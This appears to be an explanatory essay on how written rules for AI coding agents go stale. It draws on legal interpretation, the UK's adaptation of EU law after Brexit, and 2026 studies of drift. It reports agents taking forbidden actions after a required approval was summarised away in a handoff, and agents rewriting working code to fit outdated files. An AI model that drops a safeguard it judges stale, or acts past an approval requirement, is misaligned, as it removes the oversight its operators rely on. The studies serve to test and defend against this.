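These theories describe how to change the facts in F, but they don't carry over directly to the rules. Leite and Slota (2021) review methods for updating logic programs, which are sets of formal rules that a computer can reason with. They report that these methods have the same aims as belief update but rest on fundamentally different principles, and that this difference has so far prevented a single framework for both. An agent with a perfect list of changes would still have to work out what each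 rule was for.

### Text, purpose and authority

It is often difficult to tell what a rule is for, because most rules in instruction files come without a reason. Some tools now record a rule's purpose next to the rule, which should reduce guesswork, but a rule can have several purposes.

The approval limit might exist to prevent large losses, to keep the number of approval requests manageable, or to satisfy an auditor. If only the unit changes, all three purposes lead to a limit of 50,000 cents. But if the company also starts making ten times as many payments, someone worried about the workload would raise the limit, someone worried about losses would keep or lower it, and the auditor might not allow any change. The background-fact test is most reliable when every plausible purpose leads to the same edit, and an agent can check that without knowing which purpose the author intended.

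Judges face the same difficulty. In *Are We All Textualists Now?*, Kovner (2026), a federal judge, describes *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), a case about which drug offenders could receive less than the minimum sentence. The majority of the Supreme Court preferred a reading that separated serious offenders from less serious ones. The dissenting judges emphasised that Congress had wanted to reduce prison populations, and under their reading many more people would have qualified. Each side accused the other of relying on the law's purpose. Kovner also explains why some lawyers distrust arguments from purpose. A law is often a compromise between people who wanted different things, so its wording may be the only reliable record of what they agreed.

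This is part of the case for textualism, the view that judges should follow a law's words rather than their own idea of what it was meant to achieve. Its best-known defender, the Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, argued in *Common-Law Courts in a Civil-Law System* (1995) that "It is the law that governs, not the intent of the lawgiver." He thought that people can obey only what the legislature has published, and that judges who look for an unstated intention will ask what a sensible person would have meant and end up with their own opinion.

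Scalia's main example was a case from 1892. A New York church had hired an English clergyman, although a statute banned helping foreigners immigrate under a contract for "labor or service of any kind". The Supreme Court accepted that the words covered the contract but ruled for the church because it believed Congress had been thinking of manual labour. Scalia pointed out that the statute made exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers and singers, which would have been unnecessary if it had applied only to manual workers.

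Scalia also opposed letting courts decide that a statute had become obsolete, as the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi had proposed. He thought the legislature should deal with stale laws. He made an exception for slips that are obvious from the text itself, such as "defendant" where only "plaintiff" makes sense. "Beacon, not Beacon, is the authoritative record" would probably qualify, but the approval limit of 500 would not, because nothing in the sentence looks wrong.

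Purposivists, who think judges should read a law in the way that best serves its purpose, reply that the words often aren't enough. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller responded in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), asking, as Schauer (2008) recounts, whether the rule would apply to a group that wanted to put a military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck might well be a vehicle, but it is hard to say whether the rule should keep it out without asking what the rule is for.

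Lessig's work suggests a stronger reply for cases where the context has changed: leaving the words alone can change the rule too. The approval limit fell a hundredfold when amounts switched to cents, although nobody edited its number. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that textualists and purposivists both claim to respect the legislature's authority, but disagree most sharply when Congress probably didn't foresee the circumstances. The approval limit raises a similar problem because the payments team didn't foresee the switch to cents.

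This is a good argument for changing the rule, but it doesn't show that the interpreter should be the one to change it. Lessig later gave more weight to this concern. According to Thapar and Masterman in *Fidelity and Construction*, he argues in his later book that judges owe fidelity to their role as well as to the text's meaning, and may sometimes have to compromise one for the other.

### Agents that may edit, propose or only follow

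An agent working on an instruction file has more reason to ask questions than a court does, because the file's author can often answer the same day, while Congress might take years to amend a law. But a bulk edit may affect hundreds of lines, and nobody wants to answer hundreds of questions. How much the agent should decide for itself depends on what the team has authorised it to do.

Textualists accept amendments from anyone with the authority to make them, so they have no general objection to an agent editing rules it is allowed to edit, but they would want to know how far its authority goes. "Bring the rules up to date" plausibly allows the agent to convert the approval limit to cents. "Replace Atlas with Beacon" arguably doesn't, though a purposivist would say that whoever asked for the replacement can't have wanted the limit to become five dollars. Under the narrower instruction, it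 is safer to make the replacements that pass the test and report the other rules. Under either instruction, the agent should make small edits and say which background fact has changed, so a person can check them.

The dispute matters least if the agent may only propose edits, because a person will make the decision. The agent can speculate freely about a rule's purpose as long as it labels the speculation. For the approval limit, it should point out that Beacon takes amounts in cents and suggest 50,000. If the number of payments had also gone up, it could add that the right limit now depends on whether the team cares more about losses or workload.

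The choice is hardest for an agent that may follow the rules but not change them. A textualist would have it obey the words, except for obvious slips, and report the problem. A purposivist would have it do what the rule was meant to achieve. Often the agent can satisfy both. With the limit at five dollars, obeying the rule only leads to a few unnecessary requests. If a change of units had instead raised the limit to 50,000 dollars, the agent could still ask for approval before making a payment of 2,000 dollars, which the rule would neither require nor forbid. But if one line orders the agent to write payments to Beacon and another forbids it, the agent can't obey both, so it should stop and ask.

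Scalia's worry about judges who find their own preferences in the law applies most strongly to rules that restrict the agent itself. An agent with a payment to make can finish sooner if it concludes that the approval rule is stale. That conclusion may be right, but the agent should get a person's agreement before acting on it, because wrongly dropping the rule removes a safeguard, while wrongly keeping it usually delays somebody by a few minutes.

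## How the United Kingdom adapted European Union law

When the United Kingdom left the European Union, its government had about twenty thousand laws to consider. The government's factsheet *The Repeal Bill* counted more than 12,000 EU regulations in force and around 7,900 British instruments that put other EU law into effect. Ministers expected to need 800 to 1,000 new instruments to correct these laws.

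While the UK was a member, EU law applied there through the European Communities Act 1972. As Cowie (2023) explains in *Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023*, a briefing for members of Parliament, simply repealing that Act would have left large gaps in British law. Parliament therefore passed the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*, which kept the British laws that implemented EU rules and converted EU regulations into British ones. The switch took place at the end of 2020. The law was supposed to have much the same effect afterwards, but a lot of the text assumed that the UK was a member state. Some provisions gave tasks to EU agencies that no longer had a role in Britain, or set quotas under schemes the UK had left.

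### The deficiencies in section 8

Section 8 of the Act gave ministers a temporary power to correct these "deficiencies" by regulation. It lists several kinds.

| Kind of deficiency | Example | What the correction needs |
|---|---|---|
| No practical application | An article telling member states to pass national laws | Usually deletion, after checking that nothing else relies on it |
| Functions of EU bodies | A project needs an opinion from the European Commission | A decision: give the job to a British body, or drop the requirement |
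| Reciprocal arrangements | The UK and EU states recognise rights of each other's citizens | A decision on substance |
| Other arrangements that depend on membership or the EU treaties | Quotas under a common scheme | A decision on substance |
| Effect left unclear by the conversion itself (added in 2020) | Two readings of a converted rule | New words, once somebody has decided what the rule should do |
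| Functions or restrictions missing from British law | An EU directive gave an agency a task that British law never mentioned | A decision, then a new provision |
| EU references that are no longer appropriate | "Other EEA States" | Usually a change of words |

The last example comes from the official notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*. British planning rules required consultation with "other EEA States" about developments that might damage the environment across a border. (The EEA, or European Economic Area, consists of the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.) The word "other" implied that the UK was in the EEA. Deleting the word let the consultations continue as before.

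Laws that required the Commission's opinion were harder to adapt. If a law allowed a project only after the Commission had given its opinion, and the Commission stopped giving opinions to the UK, the project could never start. A drafter could replace the Commission's name with a British body's, but only after a minister had decided that a British body should give the opinion.

The old text on reciprocal rights might still have worked, since British law could have gone on recognising the rights of EU citizens without any change to the wording. The notes treat this as a deficiency because, without an agreement, EU countries would no longer owe the same rights to British citizens. Whether to keep, limit or remove the rights was a political choice that no reading of the text could settle.

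According to the notes on section 8 of the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018*, a British law might implement a directive but leave out a task that the directive gave to an EU agency. This did no harm while the agency was doing the work, but after Brexit nobody would be doing it. Searching the British law for EU names would not reveal the gap, because the text did not mention the task.

Ministers could use the power to change Acts of Parliament, but not to raise taxes, create serious criminal offences or set up new public authorities. According to the UK Government's *The correcting power*, they also couldn't use it to change laws merely "because the Government did not like them before exit". This limit is close to the humility Lessig asks of a translator. However, section 8 defines a deficiency as whatever the minister "considers" to be one, so the restraint depended partly on ministers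 and on how closely Parliament checked their work. The power expired at the end of 2022.

### Data protection law before and after

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. The *Data Protection, Privacy and Electronic Communications (Amendments etc) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* turned the copy of it in British law into the "UK GDPR". Most of their text consists of instructions such as for "the Union", substitute "the United Kingdom". Each instruction resembles a find-and-replace command but applies only to a particular article, and often to a single occurrence. For example, one clause of Article 23 contains "of the Union or of a Member State" twice. The drafters deleted the first occurrence and changed the second to "of the United Kingdom".

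The same care shows in their treatment of three terms.

| Term | Where | What the drafters did |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Article 45, assessing other countries' data protection | Replaced with "the Secretary of State" |
| Commission | Article 12, designing standard privacy icons | Gave the power to the Information Commissioner |
| Commission | Article 59, receiving annual reports | Omitted |
| Supervisory authority | Article 33, receiving reports of data breaches | Replaced with "the Commissioner" |
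| Supervisory authority | Article 57, working with "another supervisory authority" | Replaced with "a foreign designated authority" |
| Supervisory authority | Articles 60 to 76, cooperation within the EU | Omitted |
| Third country | Article 4, definitions | Defined as anywhere outside the United Kingdom |
| Third country | Transfers to places the EU already trusted | Covered by transitional rules |

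The United Kingdom split the European Commission's jobs under the GDPR between different British authorities. The Secretary of State, a government minister, became responsible for deciding whether a foreign country protects data well enough. Responsibility for the icons went to the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, because it had the necessary expertise, according to the *Explanatory Memorandum to the Data Protection, Privacy and Electronic Communications (Amendments etc)* (2019) from DCMS, the responsible department. Replacing "Commission" with either name throughout would have assigned some jobs to the wrong authority.

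"Supervisory authority" was easier, since it usually meant the national regulator and the UK has one. But Article 57 requires each regulator to work with others, and replacing the term everywhere with "the Commissioner" would have left the Commissioner coordinating with "another Commissioner". The drafters instead used a term there for foreign authorities under a separate international data protection convention, to which the UK still belonged. They removed the articles on joint investigations and on the board of EU regulators because the Commissioner no longer had a seat on that board.

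The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to "third countries" but doesn't define the phrase. While the UK was an EU member, the phrase meant countries outside the EEA, so a British company could send payroll data to Paris as freely as to Leeds. The UK's drafters kept the phrase in the transfer rules and defined it in Article 4 as a country or territory outside the United Kingdom, which now included every EU member. Because the phrase itself stayed the same, a lawyer comparing the old and new transfer rules could miss the change in its meaning.

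The definition alone would have required British companies to find a new legal basis for transfers to Paris. A schedule to the *Data Protection Act 2018* therefore treats all EEA states as if the Secretary of State had already approved them. It does the same for Gibraltar, EU institutions and countries the Commission had approved, including Switzerland and Japan. DCMS justified approving the EEA states on the grounds that their data protection rules closely matched Britain's. As a result, data can still go to France even though it is a third country under the definition. The UK has since revised its transfer rules. Leiu reports in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* that a new "data protection test" took effect on 5 February 2026.

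British law could cover data transfers in only one direction. The EU's own GDPR governed transfers from the EU to the UK, and under it the UK became a third country by leaving the EU, with no change to the text. Article 782 of the 2020 trade agreement, in a copy published by the law firm Travers Smith, provides that these transfers would not count as transfers to a third country for a limited period, as long as the UK kept its converted data protection law in place.

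Even a correct replacement could change who had obligations under a rule. Article 27 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires some companies outside "the Union" to appoint a representative inside it. Once "the United Kingdom" replaced "the Union", the rule could require a French company with British customers to appoint a representative in Britain, which it had not needed before.

The drafters also had to change numbers. They converted the GDPR's maximum fines of 10 and 20 million euros into 8.7 and 17.5 million pounds, and changed the age at which children can consent to online services using their data from 16 to 13. The EU text let countries choose an age as low as 13, and the UK had already done so, so leaving 16 in place would have changed the law.

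A small edit to Article 85 is harder to explain as mere continuity. It replaced a duty on member states, which "shall" provide exemptions for journalism, among other things, with an option for the Secretary of State, who "may" provide them. Little changed at once, because British law already contained such exemptions.

### Enacting a rule for reading the old text

Parliament can also leave old laws as they are and pass a rule for reading them. Under section 10 of the Interpretation Act 1978, a reference in an Act to the monarch reigning when it was passed means the present monarch, unless the Act shows a contrary intention. When Elizabeth II died in September 2022, references to "Her Majesty" in the Acts of her reign became references to Charles III without anyone having to edit them.

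This works because each new monarch takes over the legal functions of the previous one. It would have worked badly for the European Commission, whose functions went to different bodies or disappeared. A rule for reading "Commission" as "Secretary of State" would have caused the same errors as replacing the words.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* uses a more flexible rule. It abolishes the office of Information Commissioner, held by one person, and transfers its functions to an Information Commission run by a board. References to the Commissioner in any law "or other document" count as references to the Commission, but only "so far as is appropriate". The rule can therefore apply to contracts and letters that no government drafter will see, but every reader has to know about it and decide whether the substitution is appropriate in each case.

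The government also chose to change the text. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026) replace "Information Commissioner" with "Information Commission" in one Act after another, starting with one from 1953. In the debate on the regulations (Hansard, 2026), the minister, Lord Leong, said the changes would give full legal clarity and that he expected the new body to take over later that spring. Lord Clement-Jones, who opposed the reform itself, agreed that failing to update the references would invite ambiguity across hundreds of pieces of legislation.

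The change from Commissioner to Commission suits bulk replacement about as well as any in law, because the Commission inherits all of the Commissioner's functions. But some rules depended on the regulator being a person, so Parliament replaced the whole schedule on how the office was constituted, and the 2026 regulations let the last Commissioner keep an existing pension arrangement while serving as the Commission's first chair.

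The new name also gives "Commission" two meanings in the Data Protection Act 2018. "The Commission" now means the British regulator, but the list of approved countries still cites "Commission Decisions" on Switzerland and Japan, which the European Commission made. Anyone who later runs a bulk replacement on "Commission" in that Act will have to distinguish the two.

Rules about how to read old references don't always satisfy the people who rely on them. Under the GDPR, references to the EU's 1995 data protection directive already counted as references to the GDPR. The British government still wrote the GDPR's definition of consent into the UK's rules on electronic marketing, to make the position clear, according to DCMS. The same regulations that added the definition then had to change "GDPR" to "UK GDPR" in it.

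### Netscape Communicator in the 2020 trade agreement

Outdated wording can also survive when somebody should have changed it. Page 921 of the December 2020 trade agreement between the UK and the EU, in a passage on encrypting shared data, gives Netscape Communicator as an example of "modern e-mail software packages". The program's last major release was in 1997, according to Criddle's *Brexit deal mentions Netscape browser and Mozilla Mail*. The agreement also recommends 1024-bit RSA encryption and SHA-1, a method of checking that data hasn't been altered. Both were already outdated and open to attack.

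Several people traced the passage to a 2008 EU law that contains the same words. Netscape was already dated by 2008, so the law's drafters may have copied the passage from something older. Bill Buchanan, a professor of cryptography, told Criddle that the encryption methods had been a good choice about a decade earlier but there was "little excuse" for including them now.

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, replied that the paragraphs "set out the legally prescribed measures for cooperation". It also said it used the latest technology to share the data and followed National Cyber Security Centre guidance. If so, the passage probably did little harm, because the people exchanging the data weren't relying on it. But in its reply the ministry didn't defend the description of Netscape as modern, and a newcomer who followed the text would have chosen weak encryption.

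The correcting power in section 8 would not have helped even if the passage had been in converted EU law instead of a treaty. The power covered only problems that arose from leaving the EU, and Netscape had gone out of date for other reasons. Cowie notes that in 2023 Parliament gave ministers a permanent power to update converted law as technology changes.

### Errors in the corrections

The corrections contained mistakes of their own. In three places, the 2019 regulations misquote the GDPR's "Member States" as "Members States". A lawyer would see at once what was meant, but a program that followed the instructions literally would find no match and leave the old text in place.

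A draft of the 2019 regulations gave 29 March 2018, which had already passed, as the starting date for some provisions. The final version has 29 March 2019. DCMS also admits an earlier error, unrelated to Brexit. Two paragraphs of the Data Protection Act 2018 were supposed to update references in existing law while keeping that law unchanged, but shortly before the Act became law, officials noticed that the paragraphs wouldn't do this. It was too late to amend the bill, so the government never brought the paragraphs into force and replaced them through the 2019 regulations.

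Some corrections were out of date before they took effect. Their drafters had assumed that EU law would stop applying on "exit day", when the UK left, but the withdrawal agreement then added a transition period that lasted until the end of 2020. The government had to change "exit day" to "IP completion day", the legal name for the end of that period, in regulations that had not yet started to apply. It couldn't make the change everywhere, because ministers still wanted to repeal the European Communities Act on exit day. Parliament therefore repealed that Act and, Cowie explains, recreated its effect for another eleven months.

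Official figures cover the number of laws involved but not the number of drafting errors. In June 2022 the government published a catalogue of just over 2,400 pieces of converted or preserved EU law. By July 2023 it had grown to more than 4,900, of which over 1,100 had already expired or been changed, repealed or replaced. The government accepted that the catalogue was still incomplete.

Ministers had proposed a law that would have cancelled most of this legislation at the end of 2023 unless they acted to save it. A rule that nobody had catalogued could have lapsed without anyone deciding that it should. Critics warned of legal uncertainty and an impossible workload for departments. The government instead named 587 instruments to revoke in whole or in part and left the rest in force.

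## How the meaning of written rules drifts

When the UK left the EU, the phrase "third country" stayed in its data transfer rules and began to include France. Lawyers knew when this would happen and had time to prepare. Most rules change meaning with less warning. Drift is a gradual change in what a document means in practice, with or without a change in its wording.

A rule's effect depends on its text, its context and its reader, so a change in any of these can cause drift. Under the payments team's rule, for example, a person must approve any payment above 500. If amounts switch from dollars to cents, the limit falls to five dollars. If an agent shortens the file and writes "Large payments may need approval", the limit disappears. If the company adopts a new model that counts refunds as payments, more transactions go to a person for approval, even though the rule and the payment system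 haven't changed.

### Names that disappear from the code

The easiest drift to detect is a reference to something that no longer exists. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) searches for such references in instruction files. It uses DOCER, an older program for finding outdated references in README files (a project's introductory pages) and wikis, with its settings unchanged.

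DOCER picks out everything in the current instruction file that looks like a piece of code, such as a function name, a script or a file path. It then searches for each name in the project's code from the day someone first committed the instruction file, and in the latest version. A name that occurs only in the old version counts as stale. If a name occurs in neither, DOCER discards it on the assumption that it never referred to the code. The search skips README files and instruction files, since otherwise every name would turn up in the file that mentions it.

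Treude and Baltes ran this check on 612 instruction files from 356 randomly chosen repositories. Of the 18,048 names that had been in the code at the start, 230 were gone. These were in 82 repositories (23.0% of the sample), most of which had only one or two. For example, one AGENTS.md file still pointed to a conversion script that the project no longer contained.

The 23.0% is a rough figure. When one of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names, 32 were outdated, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. The false alarms were mostly ordinary English words that had once happened to appear in the code. But DOCER also misses any name that was added to the code after the instruction file's first commit and later removed. Treude and Baltes treat the result as a sign that the method works, not as a measurement of how common the problem is.

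A larger limitation is that DOCER only checks whether names exist. Suppose the payments company's programs still call Atlas to look up old payments. "Write new payments to Atlas" would pass the check because the name is still in the code, even though Atlas no longer accepts new payments. The approval limit of 500 would pass too, since it isn't a name. After a bulk replacement, even "Beacon, not Beacon, is the authoritative record" would pass, because Beacon exists.

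The check can also flag a correct rule. One stale name was `tsyringe`, a library that a Microsoft project had stopped using. If the project's instructions had said "Don't use `tsyringe`", DOCER would have flagged that line too, once the team had complied by removing the last use of the library.

The two cases that Xu and Wu dated show the difference. A search for the deleted document that Codex's AGENTS.md file still mentioned would have failed from the day of the deletion. Supabase's outdated skill file would probably have passed the same kind of search throughout, because the name "React" was in the code before and after the upgrade. Treude and Baltes suggest adapting another kind of existing tool, which compares the version numbers in installation instructions with the versions a project uses. Such a tool might have caught the mention of React 18, but not the advice that depended on it.

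### Rules that the code never followed

A mismatch between a rule and the code doesn't prove that anything has drifted. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked two kinds of statement in 3,602 instruction files from open-source projects. Path claims give the location of something, as in "API handlers live in `src/server/routes/`". Dependency rules specify which parts of a program may use which other parts or libraries, as in "the core layer cannot import api, cli or utils".

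The path claims were mostly accurate. A program failed to find 5.3% of the 41,090 paths, but many of the missing paths were examples or were on a user's own computer. After reviewing a sample by hand, Ghimire and Damian estimated that 2.2% of the claims were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' README files.

They also replayed each project's history to see when the errors arose. Of 44,732 path claims that were correct when written, 2.6% went stale during the study, typically within three weeks. Developers or their agents removed or corrected 61% of these stale claims, usually in the same commit that moved the code. The remaining 39% were still there at the end, and half of them had been wrong for 59 days or more. Whoever moves the code seems to either update the instruction file immediately or leave it for a long time. The study followed the typical claim for less than two months,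 though, so it can't show how much drift builds up over years.

Dependency rules gave a different result. Claude Opus 5.5 picked out 357 of them from 1,645 candidate sentences and translated those it could into a form that an ordinary program could test, which produced 184 separate rules. The program compared these rules with the code's import statements, the lines in which one file calls on another file or a library. It flagged 51 rules as already broken on the day they were written. Ghimire reviewed all 51 and confirmed 33, or 18% of the 184. In 15 of the other 18 cases, Claude's translation didn't match the original sentence or left out an exception, so turning rules into automatic checks can introduce new errors.

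In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first instruction file. Only four rules held at first and then failed, by the program's count. Most of the broken rules were therefore already broken when they were written, rather than drifting later. The people who wrote them seem to have been describing the code they wanted. One project's file included the rule "Do not import MUI; we are actively removing it", about a library of buttons, menus and other interface parts. The code imported MUI in 132 places when the rule was written and in 74 by the end of the study. Another project banned a library from its business code and had 107 violations on both dates.

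This is a problem for any agent that updates instruction files by comparing them with the code. Supabase's skill file needed to change because the code had changed, but the MUI rule needed to stay because the team was still updating the code to follow it. An agent that changed the MUI rule to match the 74 remaining imports would reverse the team's decision.

Dates can help separate the two cases. If the conflicting code is older than the rule, the author probably knew about it and wanted it to change. If the code is newer, as at Supabase, either the rule has gone stale or someone has broken it. Version history records both dates, so an agent can compare them before editing. New violations appear rare. Among 7,480 later commits to code covered by these rules, Ghimire and Damian confirmed 14 that broke one. Agents had helped with five of the 14, which is too few to tell whether agents break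 such rules more often than people do.

The MUI rule also helps by saying that the removal is still under way, a hint that most of the files didn't give. Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change, which would tell an agent not to treat the old code as a model.

### Damage from repeated edits

A rule can also change while the project around it stays the same, if agents keep rewriting the file that contains it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives such rewriting. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents found online and covers 52 professional fields, from accounting to music notation.

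Every task in DELEGATE-52 comes with a second task that reverses it. In one example, a model has to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it has to merge the files back into one list in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original, so the researchers can measure the damage without writing a correct answer for every task. They chained ten of these round trips, making 20 edits in all.

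To compare the documents, they wrote a program for each field that extracts the content and ignores differences in presentation. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score sharply.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
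| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

An undamaged document scores 100. The 19 models that Laban and colleagues tested lost an average of 50% of the content. The three strongest, which are the top three in the table, lost an average of 25%.

About 80% of the damage came from round trips in which the score fell by at least ten points, while many others left the document almost intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one of these large failures in 38% of its runs. Finding no errors in the first few edits therefore doesn't mean the later ones are safe. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. In a set of rules, an alteration is arguably worse, because an approval limit changed from 500 to 5,000 still looks like a rule, and agents will follow it.

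These errors are almost the opposite of those that find-and-replace makes. A `sed` command changes every line that contains the old name and no others. A model that rewrites the whole file can correctly keep the old name in "Payments before March 2025 are in Atlas", but it might damage a line that nobody asked it to change.

Laban and colleagues found that all four GPT models they tested scored lower with tools to read files, write files and run code than without them, although such tools should in principle help. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models still wrote out many of the files themselves instead of changing them with code, and the researchers had chosen tasks that a short script couldn't complete. The test setup was also much simpler than a commercial coding agent.

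Some of the other results suggest that instruction files are at less risk than the averages imply. Splitting, merging and sorting a document did more damage than local changes to its wording, so updating a few names is probably safer than reorganising the file. The models also did better on shorter documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. The typical public skill is close to the shorter size. But a coding agent usually has a lot of other text in its context, and the models did worse when the researchers included related documents that the task didn't need.

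Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* answered questions about the study in May 2026. It described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and pointed out that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their own work. It also noted that Python code lost less than 1% on average. There seem to be no published scores for newer models. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so those available in late 2026 would very likely lose less than 25%, though nobody can say how much less.

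### Constraints that weaken when agents hand over work

DELEGATE-52 measures how much content survives, but a rule can lose its force while most of its content is still there. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in handoffs, the notes one agent writes so that another can continue its work.

In one example, a company wants to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but the security team hasn't yet given the required approval. A reviewing agent correctly reports that the missing approval blocks the task. The handoff then describes the approval as a formality that someone will complete later. The next agent mentions that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

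Each trial had three stages. A model with access to all the rules looked for the constraint, a model wrote the handoff, and another model chose an action after reading the handoff but not the original rules. The analysis included only the 1,296 trials in which the first model found the constraint, so any later failure came from the handoff or from the way the last model read it. The two measures were whether the handoff still made the action depend on the missing condition and whether the last model chose the forbidden action.

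| How the handoff treated the constraint | Constraint weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Copied it in full | 0% | 0% |
| Summarised it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to deal with | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it several times | 97.2% | 31.9% |

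Several rounds of summarising damaged nearly every constraint but led to the forbidden action only about half as often as leaving the approval to the next agent did. A handoff can therefore be badly damaged without causing visible harm that time. Five other language models judged a sample of 240 handoffs with the type of each handoff hidden, and their majority verdict on whether the constraint still applied matched the automatic scoring in 93% of the clear cases.

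The experiment shows that a summary can keep the subject of a rule and lose the requirement, but these percentages don't measure how often ordinary handoffs go wrong. The researchers set up each kind of handoff deliberately, and they told the last model to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it. A model that went ahead after reading "the approval is a formality" was therefore partly following its instructions. The tasks were also invented, with a short list of possible actions.

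Sun and colleagues then tried to repair the damage. They define a complete constraint as one that states that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can authorise it and what to do in the meantime. They gave each of 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, to two models. Before the repair, the models recognised the constraint in 6.2% of runs and chose the forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four parts restored, they recognised it in 99.2% of runs and never chose the forbidden action.

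The four parts did not matter equally. In a separate test with newly written handoffs, restoring only the statement that the action must stop cut the rate of forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while restoring only the missing condition left it at 73.4%. The models needed to know that the missing approval prevented them from acting, not just that it was missing.

The same could happen to an instruction file. An agent might shorten "Ask a person to approve any payment above 500" to "Payments above 500 raise approval questions", which keeps the number and the topic but drops the requirement. A search for "500" finds both versions, and DOCER would flag neither. Many projects have their agents update the instruction file, so a weakened summary from one session can become the written rule for all later ones.

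The models also differed greatly in how often they weakened or lost the constraint. DeepSeek's V4 Pro with reasoning turned off did so in 70.4% of trials across all kinds of handoff. In a smaller set of trials with other models, GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so in 2.9% and never chose the forbidden action. A team that tests its handoffs with one model can't assume another will preserve the same constraints.

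### Old instructions and new models

Even if nobody edits a rule and the project stays the same, a different reader may act on it differently. Two judges, for example, can find opposite requirements in one statute. Sun and colleagues tested a version of this by giving the same models the same 64 handoffs with new instructions to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, though the new prompt also showed the possible safe alternatives, which may have helped.

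The handoffs were as damaged as before, with the constraint weakened or missing in 95.3% of them. A later reader without the extra instruction would be just as likely to go wrong. A team that sees only the good result might not realise that its written record needs repair.

More often, a rule gets a new reader because the model changes. Different agents can respond differently to the same file. In Xu and Wu's experiment with outdated instruction files, Codex sometimes rewrote working code to match the file, while Claude Code left the existing code alone.

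Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026), a guide for teams that use coding agents, says that people tend to add a rule whenever a model makes a mistake but seldom remove it when a better model arrives. Some leftover rules are harmless encouragement, such as "Take a deep breath," but others affect the work. "Read every file before making a change" might once have restrained a model that edited too hastily. Microsoft says rigid directions like this can make a capable model explore the project unnecessarily, or can conflict with its tools.

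The background-fact test covers these cases if the list of facts includes facts about the model reading the rules. "Read every file" depended on the model otherwise skipping files it needed. Once a model no longer skips them, the rule is stale, even though nothing in the project has changed. "The `legacy/` directory is still used in production" depends only on the project, so a better model needs that information as much as the old one did.

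Microsoft therefore recommends that teams review the whole file whenever they adopt a much more capable model, and sort each instruction into one of four groups: keep, remove, move to a more specific file, or verify. The team then tests the model on some typical tasks with the shorter file and adds an instruction back only if the model repeatedly fails without it. The guide also advises against writing separate instructions for each model, because models change faster than a project's structure and several products may load the same file.

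Testing on typical tasks works well for rules about everyday habits but is much less reliable for a rule that matters once a year. A model could complete fifty ordinary tasks without having a reason to write customer data to a log, so its success would not show whether it still needs the rule against doing so. Microsoft avoids this problem by telling teams to keep rules that prevent serious mistakes, whichever model they use. It also suggests reserving words such as "always" and "never" for rules that have no exceptions.

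The guide offers practical advice but no measurements. A direct test would be to give one unchanged instruction file to an old model and its successor, then compare how they handle each rule. Sun and colleagues' replays come close, but the replays changed the readers' instructions, not the models.

A change of reader is also harder to trace than the other causes of drift. Version history shows who edited a rule and when the code around it changed, but the choice of model often isn't stored in the project. For example, Xu and Wu started Claude Code with `--model sonnet` and got Claude Sonnet 5.5. After the next release, the same command would presumably start a different model, even with the instruction file unchanged.

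## What coding agents do when a rule contradicts the code

A coding agent will often read both a stale rule and the code that contradicts it. It can then notice the mismatch, report it, obey the rule anyway, or repair whichever is wrong. A careful human colleague would probably do several of these together, but in experiments from 2026, agents regularly did one without the others. Some accurately described the conflict to the user but still obeyed the stale rule in the same task.

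### Forty projects with stale instruction files

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects to see whether an agent follows the existing code or the instruction file. Each project had three to eight working modules (files of code), passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. To write the feature, an agent had to choose four or five times between a convention used throughout the existing code and a different one required by the instruction file. In some projects, for example, the instruction file required `print` for progress messages while every module used `logging`. The 16 kinds of choice also included how to store amounts of money and how one module imports another. The feature requests described only what the program should do.

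An agent that obeys a rule might have done the same thing without it. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) determined what models do by default, partly by testing nine models without the rules. All 12 models in its main test were worse at following rules that went against those defaults, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Xu and Wu accounted for defaults by testing each kind of choice in both directions, so in other projects the file required `logging` and the code used `print`. A model that ignored both the file and the code and always used its default convention would therefore match each of them about half the time.

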